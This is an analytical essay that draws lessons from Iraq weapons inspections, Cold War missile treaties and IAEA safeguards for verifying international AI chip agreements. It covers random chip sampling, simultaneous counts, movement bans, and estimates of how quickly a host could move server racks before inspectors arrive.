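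The timing of Iraq's missile violations is the best evidence that monitoring worked. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq halted its early projects under monitoring and resumed such work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC was assessing the kind of work it did itself, and other things also changed in those years, but this pattern would be expected if monitoring deterred Iraq.

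### Evidence that Iraq could not remove

Before inspectors came, Iraq stripped buildings, and in some it poured concrete over telltale features and painted the floors to defeat sampling. Chemical and biological sampling was the natural countermeasure, but UNSCOM used it late. It did not find traces of broken-down VX on process equipment until 1997. It examined fragments of special missile warheads in 1992 but did not sample them thoroughly until 1998. When inspections began, laboratories could not deal with the mix of disinfectants in some biological samples. Years later, laboratories using better methods found Iraq's anthrax strain in the same samples. Cleaning therefore delayed detection but did not reliably destroy the evidence, and UNMOVIC recommends keeping samples for 15 years.

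When Iraq burned papers, inspectors looked for copies abroad. More than 200 foreign suppliers had sold Iraq critical equipment or materials for its weapons programmes, and about 80 branches of foreign banks had handled the payments. UNSCOM learned of the missing growth medium from suppliers' records, which Iraq could not destroy. However, some companies withheld what they knew.

In March 1996 Security Council Resolution 1051 required both Iraq and the supplier to report imports of equipment that could also serve a weapons programme, as a regular part of monitoring. Inspectors checked the goods at the border or a customs depot and again after installation. UNMOVIC considered this an enormous benefit. Chip makers' sales records could give AI inspectors a similar check on a host's declarations.

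### Resolutions 707 and 1441

On 15 August, seven weeks after the chase at Falluja, the UN Security Council unanimously passed *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which ordered Iraq to stop concealing, moving or destroying anything connected with its prohibited weapons programmes. Iraq could move or destroy such things only if it first notified UNSCOM and got consent. It also had to produce the items it had kept from inspectors and let them fly planes and helicopters throughout the country without interference.

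The demand about flights had a result the following month, when the U-2 started work. The ban on movement achieved much less. Iraq left its missile-engine tools in the major's villa until the next spring and kept moving its glass production equipment between sites for another five years. This was partly because the ban covered only things related to weapons programmes, so inspectors who saw a convoy leave a barracks had to know what was on the trucks before they could call it a violation. They usually didn't know, and they had no way of stopping the trucks.

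Resolution 1441 addressed removal in November 2002. Its full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). Inspectors could now declare an exclusion zone around a site, including nearby areas and transit corridors, and Iraq then had to suspend all ground and air movement in it so that nothing left the site or changed there. Any truck driving through the zone would break the rule, whatever it carried. The Council also promised to meet as soon as inspectors reported interference. But the inspectors still relied on Iraq to stop its own traffic, and if it refused, they could only watch and report.

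The Council also made binding a letter that Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA, had sent to Iraq in October. It closed several smaller gaps:

- At sites that Iraq had not declared and nobody had inspected before, inspectors would announce the visit only on arrival.
- Iraq would provide escorts at night and on holidays, so that it could not cite a lack of minders as a reason for delay.
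- Iraq would destroy prohibited items or records only at the inspectors' request and in their presence.
- Cameras and sensors could send their data straight to Baghdad, New York and Vienna.

The resolution gave inspectors the right to interview people in private, inside or outside Iraq. UNSCOM had usually interviewed people in front of minders with a video camera.

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003. It is still hard to say how well the freeze would have worked against a host determined to break it, because Iraq turned out to have little left to move and so little reason to try. A freeze at a data centre would have to cover software and logs as well as vehicles.

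### Movement bans in the missile treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on movement bans for reasons unrelated to Iraq. Their 1972 missile agreements forbade deliberate concealment that would impede the other side's satellites. In December 1987, more than three years before the trucks left Falluja, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles and let each side inspect the other. Once inspectors had named the base they wanted to see, the host could not let any missiles or launchers covered by the treaty leave until the team arrived. START, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, used the same kind of restriction.

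The treaty ban covers the hours between the naming of a site and the inspectors' arrival. A host that removes missiles during that time breaks the treaty, and satellites might catch it. Inspectors in Iraq tried to inspect without giving notice. The missile treaties allowed some notice but restricted what the host could do during that time, which may be easier for a powerful state to accept.

The INF Treaty went further at two factories, allowing permanent guards at the gate. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* describes how Americans at Votkinsk in Russia routinely X-rayed missile canisters to confirm that they held a permitted missile, not the banned SS-20. Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored a similar plant near Salt Lake City. Under START, the two sides also notified each other of weapons movements from day to day and updated their full data every six months,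 so each side knew where the other's missiles were supposed to be even after they left their bases.

The INF countries carried out 851 inspections in 13 years. Their system was easier to run than the one in Iraq, partly because each side both inspected and hosted inspections, so it could expect the same treatment in return. The missiles and launchers were also large, few and fairly easy to recognise. AI chips are small and numerous, and if a freeze covers only named equipment, inspectors have to be able to tell that equipment from everything else on a truck.

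### The IAEA's Additional Protocol

Tuwaitha had shown that inspectors could visit a declared site regularly and still miss most of it, partly because their legal access was limited. The standard safeguards agreement, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allows routine inspectors to enter only the "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state have listed beforehand. It also requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum necessary, and caps them at two months of one inspector's time a year for a reactor. To see more, the IAEA can request a special inspection, but it must first consult the state and obtain its agreement to the extra access. If they disagree, the matter goes to a dispute procedure, or to the agency's board if it is urgent.

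The IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement, in May 1997. The IAEA says the protocol's main purpose is to give assurance about both declared and undeclared nuclear activities. States that accept it must describe all aspects of their nuclear fuel cycle and let inspectors into "any place on a site". At Tuwaitha, that access would have covered the hidden research area.

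Twenty-four hours' notice is still the general rule under the protocol. The Congressional Research Service (2017) gives that figure for locations the state has not declared. The two hours that Baker cites apply when inspectors are already at a site for a routine inspection or similar visit and ask to see another building there. The difference matters because a host given 24 hours' notice has all that time without inspectors present, while inspectors who give two hours' notice are already on the site and may notice someone loading a truck.

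Two hours is still enough to empty a filing cabinet, but inspectors can also take environmental samples, which might show what a cleared room was used for. The agency may not use the new access to "mechanistically or systematically" check everything a state has declared.

The older agreements already allow the IAEA to make a portion of its routine inspections at certain facilities without notice, choosing them at random. The IAEA discusses the practical arrangements with the state in advance, and the state may send an escort as long as the escort doesn't delay the inspectors.

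It is unclear how much the protocol has deterred cheating, mainly because it is voluntary, so a government that planned to cheat could decline to sign. By October 2004, the Arms Control Association counted 86 countries that had signed a version of it and 61 that had ratified one.

### Sensitive sites and presidential sites

UNSCOM's formal rights were far broader than anything in the Additional Protocol, but it had to negotiate to exercise them. Before June 1996, Iraq had delayed inspections without rejecting them outright. That month it declared five guard bases around Baghdad off limits, citing national security. It kept refusing access even after the Security Council unanimously demanded it, and gave way only on 22 June, after Ekeus met Tariq Aziz.

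Ekeus got his inspectors in by accepting special rules for places that Iraq called sensitive. At first only four inspectors could enter such a site. Four people take much longer than forty to secure a large compound, so Iraq regained some of the time it had lost to no-notice visits. Iraq could also decide on the spot which sites the special rules covered. The October 2002 letter reversed this and let inspectors decide how many people they needed based on the site's size and complexity.

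The dispute over presidential sites, large compounds used by Saddam Hussein and his staff, was more serious. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM inspect them like other places. In 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, the Security Council condemned Iraq's refusals of access, threatened to restrict its officials' travel, and then imposed the restrictions. In February 1998 the United Nations Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated a memorandum that opened eight presidential sites under special procedures, which required senior diplomats to accompany the inspectors. The agreement probably avoided a war that month, but a visit with a delegation of diplomats is difficult to keep secret. In Resolution 1441, the Council later gave inspectors the same access to these sites as to any other.

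Iraq had an argument for both sets of rules. The inspectors' mandate required them to respect Iraq's rights and sovereignty, and UNMOVIC conceded that Iraq's protests appeared, at least superficially, to reflect some legitimate concerns. It advised future inspectorates to get a specific mandate and adjust it when necessary, since both sides will exploit vague wording. Any AI agreement would probably face the same dispute over data centres that run military or intelligence systems.

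### Who stood behind the inspectors

None of these measures worked for long without the Security Council's backing. The standoff at the Agriculture Ministry in 1992 ended only when the Council threatened military action. UNMOVIC's first lesson was that inspectors need the united support of the Council's permanent members, because the inspected state will exploit any split among them. That support weakened during the 1990s. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain began three days of air strikes. The Council created UNMOVIC a year later, but inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, when a large American-led force was gathering in the Gulf. The strongest inspection powers yet written were therefore accompanied by an open threat of invasion,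 and UNMOVIC thought them unlikely to serve as a blueprint.

UNSCOM's links with national intelligence services did further damage. UNSCOM needed good targets for its surprise visits, and many of the early ones came from governments. Governments also paid most of its staff and supplied its satellite images, often already interpreted. This saved UNSCOM money and brought in excellent people, but it also fed suspicions about UNSCOM's independence, and at one point Iraq banned American inspectors.

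UNMOVIC tried to avoid this by hiring its own staff on United Nations contracts and accepting intelligence without giving any in return. Blix said he would dismiss anyone he found working for another agency. The policy had a drawback, as UNMOVIC acknowledged, because a government that receives nothing in return has less reason to keep sharing intelligence. But UNMOVIC also found that its own inspections produced more timely and accurate information than outside sources did, which suggests that it could manage with less outside intelligence once its inspectors knew the country. A new AI inspectorate would start without that experience.

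### What other treaties contain

Iraq is a single, extreme case. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines a wider set of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, drawn from a database compiled by a research centre at Uppsala University. The paper came out in June 2026, after a two-day research sprint in April.

All seven bans on concealment in the data come from bilateral treaties. So do all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, which are a country's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, signals intelligence and seismic sensors. This makes sense because a ban on hiding things from satellites is most valuable to a country that has them. The paper predicts that some AI monitoring, such as tracking power use or chips, will also remain in national hands, and concludes that a multilateral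 AI treaty protecting such monitoring would be new and useful.

Seven clauses are a small sample, and they may reflect only a few separate decisions because treaties between the same two governments tend to borrow from each other. The count also leaves out Resolution 707, in which a multilateral body forbade concealment but imposed the ban on a defeated country instead of negotiating it. The finding shows only that none of the multilateral treaties in the database contains such a ban, not that many countries could never agree to one. It also does not measure whether the seven bans worked.

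In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution 47 percent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate, and these inspectors use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of data such as power-grid records, chip exports and cloud use, supplemented by on-site visits. They see hiring as a serious obstacle because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

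Another proposal is to have unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. The reason given is that states tend not to demand such inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful friend. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention offers some support, since the Arms Control Association noted in 2004 that nobody had yet requested a challenge inspection under it. An automatic trigger would avoid the problem of states' reluctance, provided the host could not tamper with the data that set it off.

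## Iraq, 2002 to 2004: suspicious activity without weapons

A trigger based on unusual activity will sometimes go off at a site where nobody is hiding anything. American analysts made this kind of mistake in 2002, when they saw trucks moving around Iraqi depots and concluded that Iraq was shipping chemical weapons. After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and had made no more.

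### Weapons destroyed without proof

After the chase at Falluja in June 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had kept back. The Survey Group's final report (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004) bases its account of this mainly on Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who supervised the destruction. Bilal was told to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When he replied that this was impossible, he was told to use the air force and the missile force to help. His teams did most of the work in July. They forgot ten tons of an ingredient for mustard gas, which they burned after someone remembered it a month later.

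Iraq claimed to have no records of the destruction, but excavations could confirm parts of its account. Iraqi staff had mixed 157 tons of an ingredient for the nerve agent VX with soil, and UNSCOM's digging accounted for about that much. But UNSCOM could not verify how much VX Iraq had destroyed. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, argued that this left his colleagues "trying to prove a negative". *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter 2000) explains that Iraq had lied so often that UNSCOM struggled to accept any claim without documents or other hard evidence.

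In 2003, Iraq was still trying to prove that it had destroyed anthrax and VX ingredients twelve years earlier. *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) reports that Iraq suggested technical ways to measure how much it had poured into the ground, but Blix's experts were not very hopeful about them. Iraq also named 83 people who it said had taken part in the chemical destruction. Blix thought this more useful, since inspectors could interview them. A data-centre operator that secretly deleted a forbidden model, along with the logs, would have much the same difficulty proving that it had no copy left.

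### What Powell showed the Security Council

On 5 February 2003 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was clearing out suspect sites before inspectors arrived. His main example in *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (Powell, 2003) was an ammunition depot at Taji. He showed a satellite image of 15 bunkers and said that four of them held chemical munitions, citing a special security building and a truck that he identified as a decontamination vehicle in case of leaks. In a later image of two of the bunkers, the truck and some tents were gone and United Nations vehicles were arriving. Powell dated the clean-up to 22 December 2002, the day of the inspection, and said he suspected that someone had tipped Iraq off.

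He also showed images of trucks at three other sites in November, shortly before inspections resumed. At one, a facility linked to biological weapons, a line of trucks appeared two days before inspections began. He said analysts watched the facility regularly and almost never saw truck convoys there. The United States had seen similar "house cleaning" at close to 30 sites, he said, but he conceded, "We don't know precisely what Iraq was moving".

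Powell also played two intercepted conversations. In one, an officer worried about a "modified vehicle" assured a general that his unit had evacuated everything. In the other, from 30 January, headquarters told an officer to clean out scrap areas and abandoned areas, make sure nothing was there, and destroy the message. Powell took this as an order to remove evidence. But inspectors had found 12 empty chemical warheads two weeks earlier, and Iraq had promised to look for more, so headquarters may have been organising that search. The instruction to destroy the message is harder to explain this way.

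### The replies

Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, called the claim about trucks false. According to ReliefWeb, he pointed out that the inspectors came without notice. Iraq might still have known they were coming, since its spies had often learned UNSCOM's plans in the 1990s. But nine days after Powell's speech, Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections, all without notice, and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any in advance.

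Blix commented on only one of Powell's examples, the trucks at the munitions depot. He said the two satellite images were taken several weeks apart, so they could not show that the trucks had left just before the inspectors came. Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected a visit. Blix thought the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. When his inspectors followed up other intelligence tips, they sometimes found conventional munitions instead of prohibited weapons, which showed that Iraq was moving ordinary arms around the country.

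By then UNMOVIC had found no chemical or biological weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. It had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples and screened three-quarters of them, and the results matched Iraq's declarations. Outside experts concluded that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. Blix never told the Council that Iraq had no banned weapons. An Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and he warned against assuming that the agent existed or that it did not. The invasion ended the inspections before this question was resolved.

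### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Survey Group could search an occupied country and question officials who no longer answered to Saddam Hussein. It recovered dozens of chemical munitions, all apparently left over from before 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had made any since, and attributed the apparent halt to Iraq's wish to end sanctions and its fear of attack if anyone discovered such weapons.

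The group also reviewed 11 depots where analysts had suspected chemical weapons movements before the war. Documents, interviews and site visits suggested plausible innocent explanations. Musayyib, the depot with the strongest apparent link to chemical weapons, turned out to have had no chemical weapons activity. At Taji, investigators searched bunkers on several visits and listed rockets and aerial bombs. UNMOVIC had found six unfilled chemical warheads there in January 2003, and odd metal base plates whose purpose the group never established.

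These conclusions also rest on incomplete evidence. The Special Advisor to the DCI reports that technical experts fully evaluated less than 0.25% of more than 10,000 weapons caches, and that the group reviewed at most about a tenth of Iraq's munitions. Looting and bombing had wrecked most of the 11 depots. The report calls the group's heavy dependence on Bilal a weakness. The group also could not determine what had happened to 550 mustard shells. Most officials said the shells had burned in an accidental fire, but the former head of Iraq's military industries said Iraq had kept them. The group could not rule out a few large undiscovered caches, though everything it did find was old.

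Iraq's intelligence service ran undeclared laboratories for testing poisons throughout the years of inspections, and many of those sites had been cleared out or looted before the war. So some of the apparent concealment may have been real, even though Iraq had no weapons stockpile.

### Why the photographs misled analysts

In its March 2005 report, the WMD Commission, which the American president set up to explain the intelligence failure, traced much of the error to one type of tanker truck. These trucks had regularly accompanied Iraqi chemical weapons in the late 1980s, so when analysts saw them at depots in 2002, they assumed the trucks were accompanying chemical weapons again. The analysts saw many such shipments and concluded that Iraq had already distributed chemical weapons to its forces. They then inferred that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

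The commission objected that analysts had built each judgment on the last without carrying the uncertainty forward. If three such steps are each 80 percent likely given the one before, the final conclusion is only about 51 percent likely. The trucks might have been there to supply water or put out fires. After the war, American image analysts re-examined Musayyib using interviews with its former commanders, and concluded that they had seen "conventional maintenance and logistical activity".

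Analysts also thought that this activity had increased from March 2002, when the United States began taking many more satellite pictures of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites. Nobody had photographed Musayyib regularly before then, so analysts had no record of how many trucks normally went there. Inspectors who install new sensors at a data centre could make the same mistake, because they will see more odd events even if the host has changed nothing.

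### How much a sighting is worth

In a hypothetical example, inspectors visit 1,000 sites, of which 100 are in violation and 900 are innocent. Observers see signs of clean-up before 90 percent of visits to violators and 30 percent of visits to innocent sites, so they see clean-up at 90 violators and 270 innocent sites. Although nearly every violator shows signs of clean-up, a sighting raises the chance of a violation only from 10 percent to 25 percent (90 of 360).

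The result depends heavily on what the observer believed beforehand. An observer who thought a violation 50 percent likely would raise that to 75 percent after seeing the same clean-up, and one who started at 90 percent would go to 96. American intelligence agencies leaned towards suspicion well before 2002. Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* quotes their 1999 report to Congress, which acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of rebuilding but called it likely because of Iraq's past behaviour. Iraq's earlier evasion was a good reason for suspicion, but it also made ambiguous photographs look more conclusive than they were.

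There are several ways to get from 25 percent to something an inspectorate could act on:

- **A sign that innocent sites rarely show.** If only 3 percent of innocent sites had clean-up before a visit, a sighting would mean a 77 percent chance of violation. To know whether that is so, inspectors need records of what the site does in ordinary weeks. Powell's remark about the biological facility was an argument of this kind.
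- **A second, independent sign.** Another sign of the same strength would bring the figure to 50 percent. A second photograph of the same truck would add almost nothing.
- **Evidence of what the host moved.** If a test came back positive at 60 percent of violators and only 1 percent of innocent sites, a positive result after a sighting would bring the figure to about 95 percent. Chemical samples, shipping papers and independent witnesses can all be this strong.

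Suppose inspectors would detect traces at half the violators that had cleaned up, and never at an innocent site. If they find nothing, the chance of violation drops from 25 percent to 14 percent. Powell presented the clean bunkers at Taji as part of the evidence for concealment. A successful clean-up would leave empty bunkers, but they are even more likely if there was never anything to remove.

### Did the inspections work?

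Ritter had argued in 2000 that inspectors had disarmed Iraq. UNSCOM could not account for every last weapon, but he thought that by 1997 it had eliminated Iraq's ability to make or use weapons on a meaningful scale. A few hundred missing mustard shells did not worry him much, because an effective artillery attack takes thousands. The Survey Group's and UNMOVIC's findings on stockpiles and production largely support him. On this reading, monitoring had kept Iraq disarmed, and the governments that disbelieved the inspectors were wrong.

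The objection is that this gives inspectors credit for knowledge they did not have. Blix told the Council that inspectors did not know "every cave and corner" of Iraq, and he left open whether the missing chemical agent existed. A firmer answer came only after Iraq was occupied. Ritter was also inclined to believe Iraq's denial that it had ever put a stabilised form of VX into weapons. The Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had dropped three bombs filled with VX on Iran in 1988, though that VX may not have been the stabilised form. Ritter's confidence also depended on monitoring, which did not take place between 1998 and 2002.

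The objection is correct that inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no weapons. But they could show that the American case was weak without that proof, and Blix did this fairly well before the war in his comments on the depot.

### Proving absence at a data centre

Two articles from 2026 apply the experience of arms control to AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

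Daley then considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. He expects closer inspection to give more assurance but expose valuable secrets. Protecting those secrets would leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents could use to demand still closer inspection.

Ankit Panda and James McKeon, both from nuclear policy, are more concerned with what governments do when they are uncertain. Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the more a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to dismiss the worst case. Good verification can limit such fears. Iraq fits this view poorly, because inspectors were in the country and reporting that they had found no stockpiles, and the United States invaded anyway. It better fits their other main point, that the chief obstacles to verification have been political.

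Inspectors would see plenty of ambiguous activity at a data centre. Technicians routinely take out failed chips and servers, and a truck carrying them to a repair shop looks the same as one carrying undeclared chips to a hiding place. An operator might stop jobs to install a security update or to let inspectors open the racks safely. It might also clear screens, halt a customer's work or remove an unreleased chip design to keep trade secrets from rivals. If Daley is right, this last reason will probably be common, and a host that has broken no rule may still refuse to explain itself fully.

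An agreement could reduce these false alarms by listing the preparations a host may make and requiring it to report other removals and shutdowns in advance. Inspectors could check the host's explanation against repair orders from before the visit was announced, and use serial numbers to trace removed chips to the repair shop. Innocent hosts would then have less reason to do anything unexplained before a visit, so an unexplained clean-up would be much stronger evidence than it was in Iraq.

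## Moving chips before a count: the problem as set out in 2023

A host can use trucks to pass a chip count in two ways. It can remove undeclared chips before the inspectors see them, or it can make up for missing declared chips by bringing them back or borrowing others of the same model from another site.

Two papers from 2023 describe how inspectors could catch chips being moved before a count. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed checking a random sample of chips. Baker, who was studying nuclear inspections at about the same time, credited Shavit with the idea and built a full inspection scheme around it.

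### Shavit's random sample

Shavit assumes a host that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. To catch it, governments would keep a directory of who owns each AI chip. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make these chips, so monitors could record every chip as it left the factory and update the directory when somebody sold or broke one.

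Inspectors would then pick chips from the directory at random and ask to see them. They would first check each chip's serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, against the one they had asked for. A match shows that the host still has that chip and has not secretly sold it. Shavit's inspectors would also read each chip's activity logs, which are more relevant to paused training runs than to moved hardware.

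The inspectors could visit the data centre, or the host could send the selected servers to a neutral site. Shavit thinks the second option may appeal to hosts that don't want foreign inspectors in the building. But it is a poor way to catch moved chips, because the host has time to retrieve a chip it was using elsewhere and ship it with the others.

### Baker's scheme, step by step

Baker starts with a rule that data-centre chips must stay in chip factories, data centres, storage sites or plants that destroy old chips, except for limited periods in transit between them. A chip found anywhere else is a violation, whatever the host was using it for.

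At a declared site, inspectors begin with the random sample, which finds declared chips that are missing.

To find undeclared chips, inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and check whether the identifiers on some of them appear on the list. They also search the rooms that supposedly contain no chips with chip-detecting equipment, and cameras monitor these rooms between visits. To detect secret construction, Baker suggests comparing the building with its plans, placing simple video and sound recorders inside, and monitoring the site by satellite.

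During the search, other inspectors stand at the exits and check everything that leaves the building or a room their colleagues have not reached yet. Otherwise the staff could move hidden chips from room to room ahead of the search.

Finally, the scheme sets a minimum time that a site must keep each chip between receiving it and shipping it on. Without this rule, staff could avoid showing inspectors a chip by saying it had left the day before. Baker compares the rule to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", in which a plant operator records deliveries as they happen, in a form it cannot alter later, and keeps the material long enough for inspectors who arrive at random times to check it.

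Baker also covers chips outside the data centre. Cameras and GPS devices would track shipments, and inspectors would watch the destruction of old chips, since a host could claim to have melted chips that it had kept. A cheaper option is to make the host store old chips until they are obsolete.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a host that secretly keeps many chips, and expects some of them to catch at least 90 percent of violations on their own. The main evidence is that similar methods have worked well in nuclear arms control. Nobody had tried them on AI chips. Baker presents the scheme to show what inspectors could do, and does not recommend it as policy.

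The layers are also not fully independent, because early notice can defeat several at once. A host that learns of a visit two weeks ahead can return its missing chips before the sample and empty its back rooms before the search, and will then have nothing to carry past the guards. Only the layers that cover those two weeks, such as the cameras and the holding time, would still work.

### What 149 checks can find

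Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 200 of them, or 2 percent, are missing. By Baker's sampling formula, 149 random checks give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, and 50 checks give them a 64 percent chance. The size of the site hardly matters, so inspectors would still need about 149 checks if 2,000 chips were missing from a site with 100,000.

The result changes quickly if the host brings chips back before the count.

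| Chips returned in time | Chips still missing | Chance that 149 checks find one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 95% |
| 100 | 100 | 78% |
| 180 | 20 | 26% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% |

In the last case a bigger sample would not help. Inspectors could check all 10,000 chips and find every one in its place.

Checking identifiers makes borrowing harder. A chip borrowed from another site will pass if inspectors only count full slots, but its serial number will be wrong. The host therefore has to bring back the missing chips or falsify the identifiers, which is a form of fake hardware.

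Spare parts further weaken a plain count. AI chips usually sit in trays, thin servers that slide into a tall cabinet called a rack. Lenovo, which sells such racks with four chips to a tray, recommends keeping spare trays equal to 2 percent of the order. A site with 10,000 chips that followed this advice would have 50 spare trays holding 200 chips, enough to fill every gap in the example. Some trays will also be legitimately away for repair. The host's list therefore has to show whether each chip is installed, in storage or under repair, and inspectors have to include the storeroom and the repair shop in their sample.

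The host shouldn't see the whole sample at the start either. On average, only three of the 149 chosen chips would be among the missing 200, and the host could bring back those three far more easily than all 200. Inspectors can prevent this by naming chips one at a time, once they are inside and have people at the doors.

The checks might also disrupt the site. In estimating costs, Baker cautiously assumed that examining one chip would take 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, 149 checks scattered across the site could stop the whole site for a day. Reading serial numbers electronically would be much quicker, but inspectors would have to trust equipment that the host controls.

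Inspectors can find undeclared chips in much the same way, by sampling the racks. If 200 are mixed in with the 10,000 declared chips, checking about 152 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Once the host has moved the undeclared chips to another room, sampling the racks will not find them, and inspectors have to search for them.

### Counting several sites at once

Suppose a host declares 10,000 chips at each of two sites but has only 19,800 in all. If inspectors count the first site on Monday and the second on Thursday, the host can have 10,000 chips at the first site on Monday, then truck 200 of them to the second before Thursday, and both counts will match the declaration. If two teams count both sites on the same day, at least one site will be short.

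The IAEA faces the same problem with nuclear material, which a state could show at one plant and then another. To prevent this, it uses simultaneous inspections, in which inspectors visit two or more facilities at the same time or close enough together that the state can't present the same material twice.

The time allowed between counts depends on how long the host needs to pack, move and unpack the chips. If two sites are a day's drive apart, counting both on the same afternoon is soon enough. If they are two buildings on one campus, inspectors would have to count both at almost the same time or guard the route between them. They could also seal the chips they have already counted. According to Baker, the IAEA verifies about 25,000 seals a year. Seals would be more of a nuisance on racks than on stored nuclear material, because technicians have to open racks to replace failed parts.

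Baker's holding time would give inspectors much longer to count the second site. If every chip that arrives at a site has to stay for 30 days, chips borrowed for Monday's count can't be returned by Thursday. Inspectors could count the second site at any point in those 30 days and find it short. If the host sent the chips back early, cameras at the loading docks would record a second violation.

Counting chips only at the declared sites won't catch a host that keeps some of them in a secret building between counts and returns them for each one, because every site will be complete on the day. Counting all the sites simultaneously still makes this harder, because a host with chips missing from five sites has to return all of them within the same few hours and can't use the same trucks and crew for one site after another.

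Shavit raises a related problem, in which several owners each contribute a few chips to one forbidden training run, perhaps because their government forces them to. Inspectors who audit only one owner would be looking for a very small share of its chips. Shavit suggests treating all the owners as one and sampling from their combined chips. This takes many more checks, so Shavit thinks it is probably feasible only for the largest runs. None of these counts would catch a host that leaves its chips in place and moves the work elsewhere.

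Simultaneous counts also need more staff. A full inventory at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, so twenty at once could occupy 200 people. Checking 149 chips is a much smaller job. Inspectors could also choose a few sites at random and announce all the visits at the same time.

### How fast a host could move 139 racks

NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a documentation page for its GB200 system, lists 18 trays of four chips in each rack, or 72 chips. A host that wanted to hide 10,000 of these chips would have to move 139 racks. A full rack weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar, so the racks would weigh about 189 tonnes in total.

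The best-documented fast move of this kind took place at Twitter in December 2022. Elon Musk, who had bought the company two months earlier, wanted to leave a rented data centre in Sacramento. A manager told him that leaving safely would take at least six to nine months. Musk went there with a few relatives and colleagues, called in more help, and moved over 700 racks in three days, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk spent Christmas Eve moving servers* (2023).

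The details come from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally...* quotes at length. Each rack weighed about 2,500 pounds, or 1.1 tonnes. An employee said contractors would have to lift the floor panels and disconnect the cables and earthquake supports underneath. Musk pried the floor open with a borrowed pocket knife and pulled the plugs himself. The crew rolled the racks out without crates and fixed them in the trucks with store-bought straps.

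Their average was about ten racks an hour, counting nights. At that rate a host would move 139 racks in 14 hours, or about 17 if heavier racks take longer to move. With 24 hours' notice it could finish comfortably. With 2 hours' notice it would move 16 to 19 racks, holding about 1,200 to 1,400 chips. If inspectors took another 3 hours to secure the building, the host would have 5 hours and could move roughly 40 to 49 racks.

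These figures are probably too high for the first few hours, since they assume that trucks and crews are ready when the announcement comes. By 3 p.m. on the first day of loading, Musk's crew had only four racks on a truck. A host could keep vehicles and workers always on call, but that might raise suspicion.

Hiding racks could take less time than the six to nine months the manager estimated for Twitter's move. Twitter had to keep serving users during the move and prepare rooms in Portland for the equipment. A host that only wants to hide its racks needs to do neither, so inspectors shouldn't base the notice period on operators' estimates for a normal move.

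The Twitter move was also conspicuous. Other people at the site watched it, executives of the company that owned the building heard about it the same afternoon and ordered a halt, and by the end of the week the crew had used every available truck in Sacramento. Twitter's service suffered for months, and Musk later called the shutdown a mistake. A host that removed undeclared chips might have no customers to notice a disruption, but it would still need trucks and workers.

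Liquid cooling adds work that the Twitter accounts do not mention. In Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, a trained technician switches off the tray, disconnects it, slides it onto a lift, blows the coolant out with compressed air for about five minutes and fills the tray with nitrogen. Ten thousand chips sit in 2,500 trays, so draining alone would take about 208 hours with one compressor. Nine compressors could drain them all within 24 hours, but a host with 2 hours would need more than a hundred.

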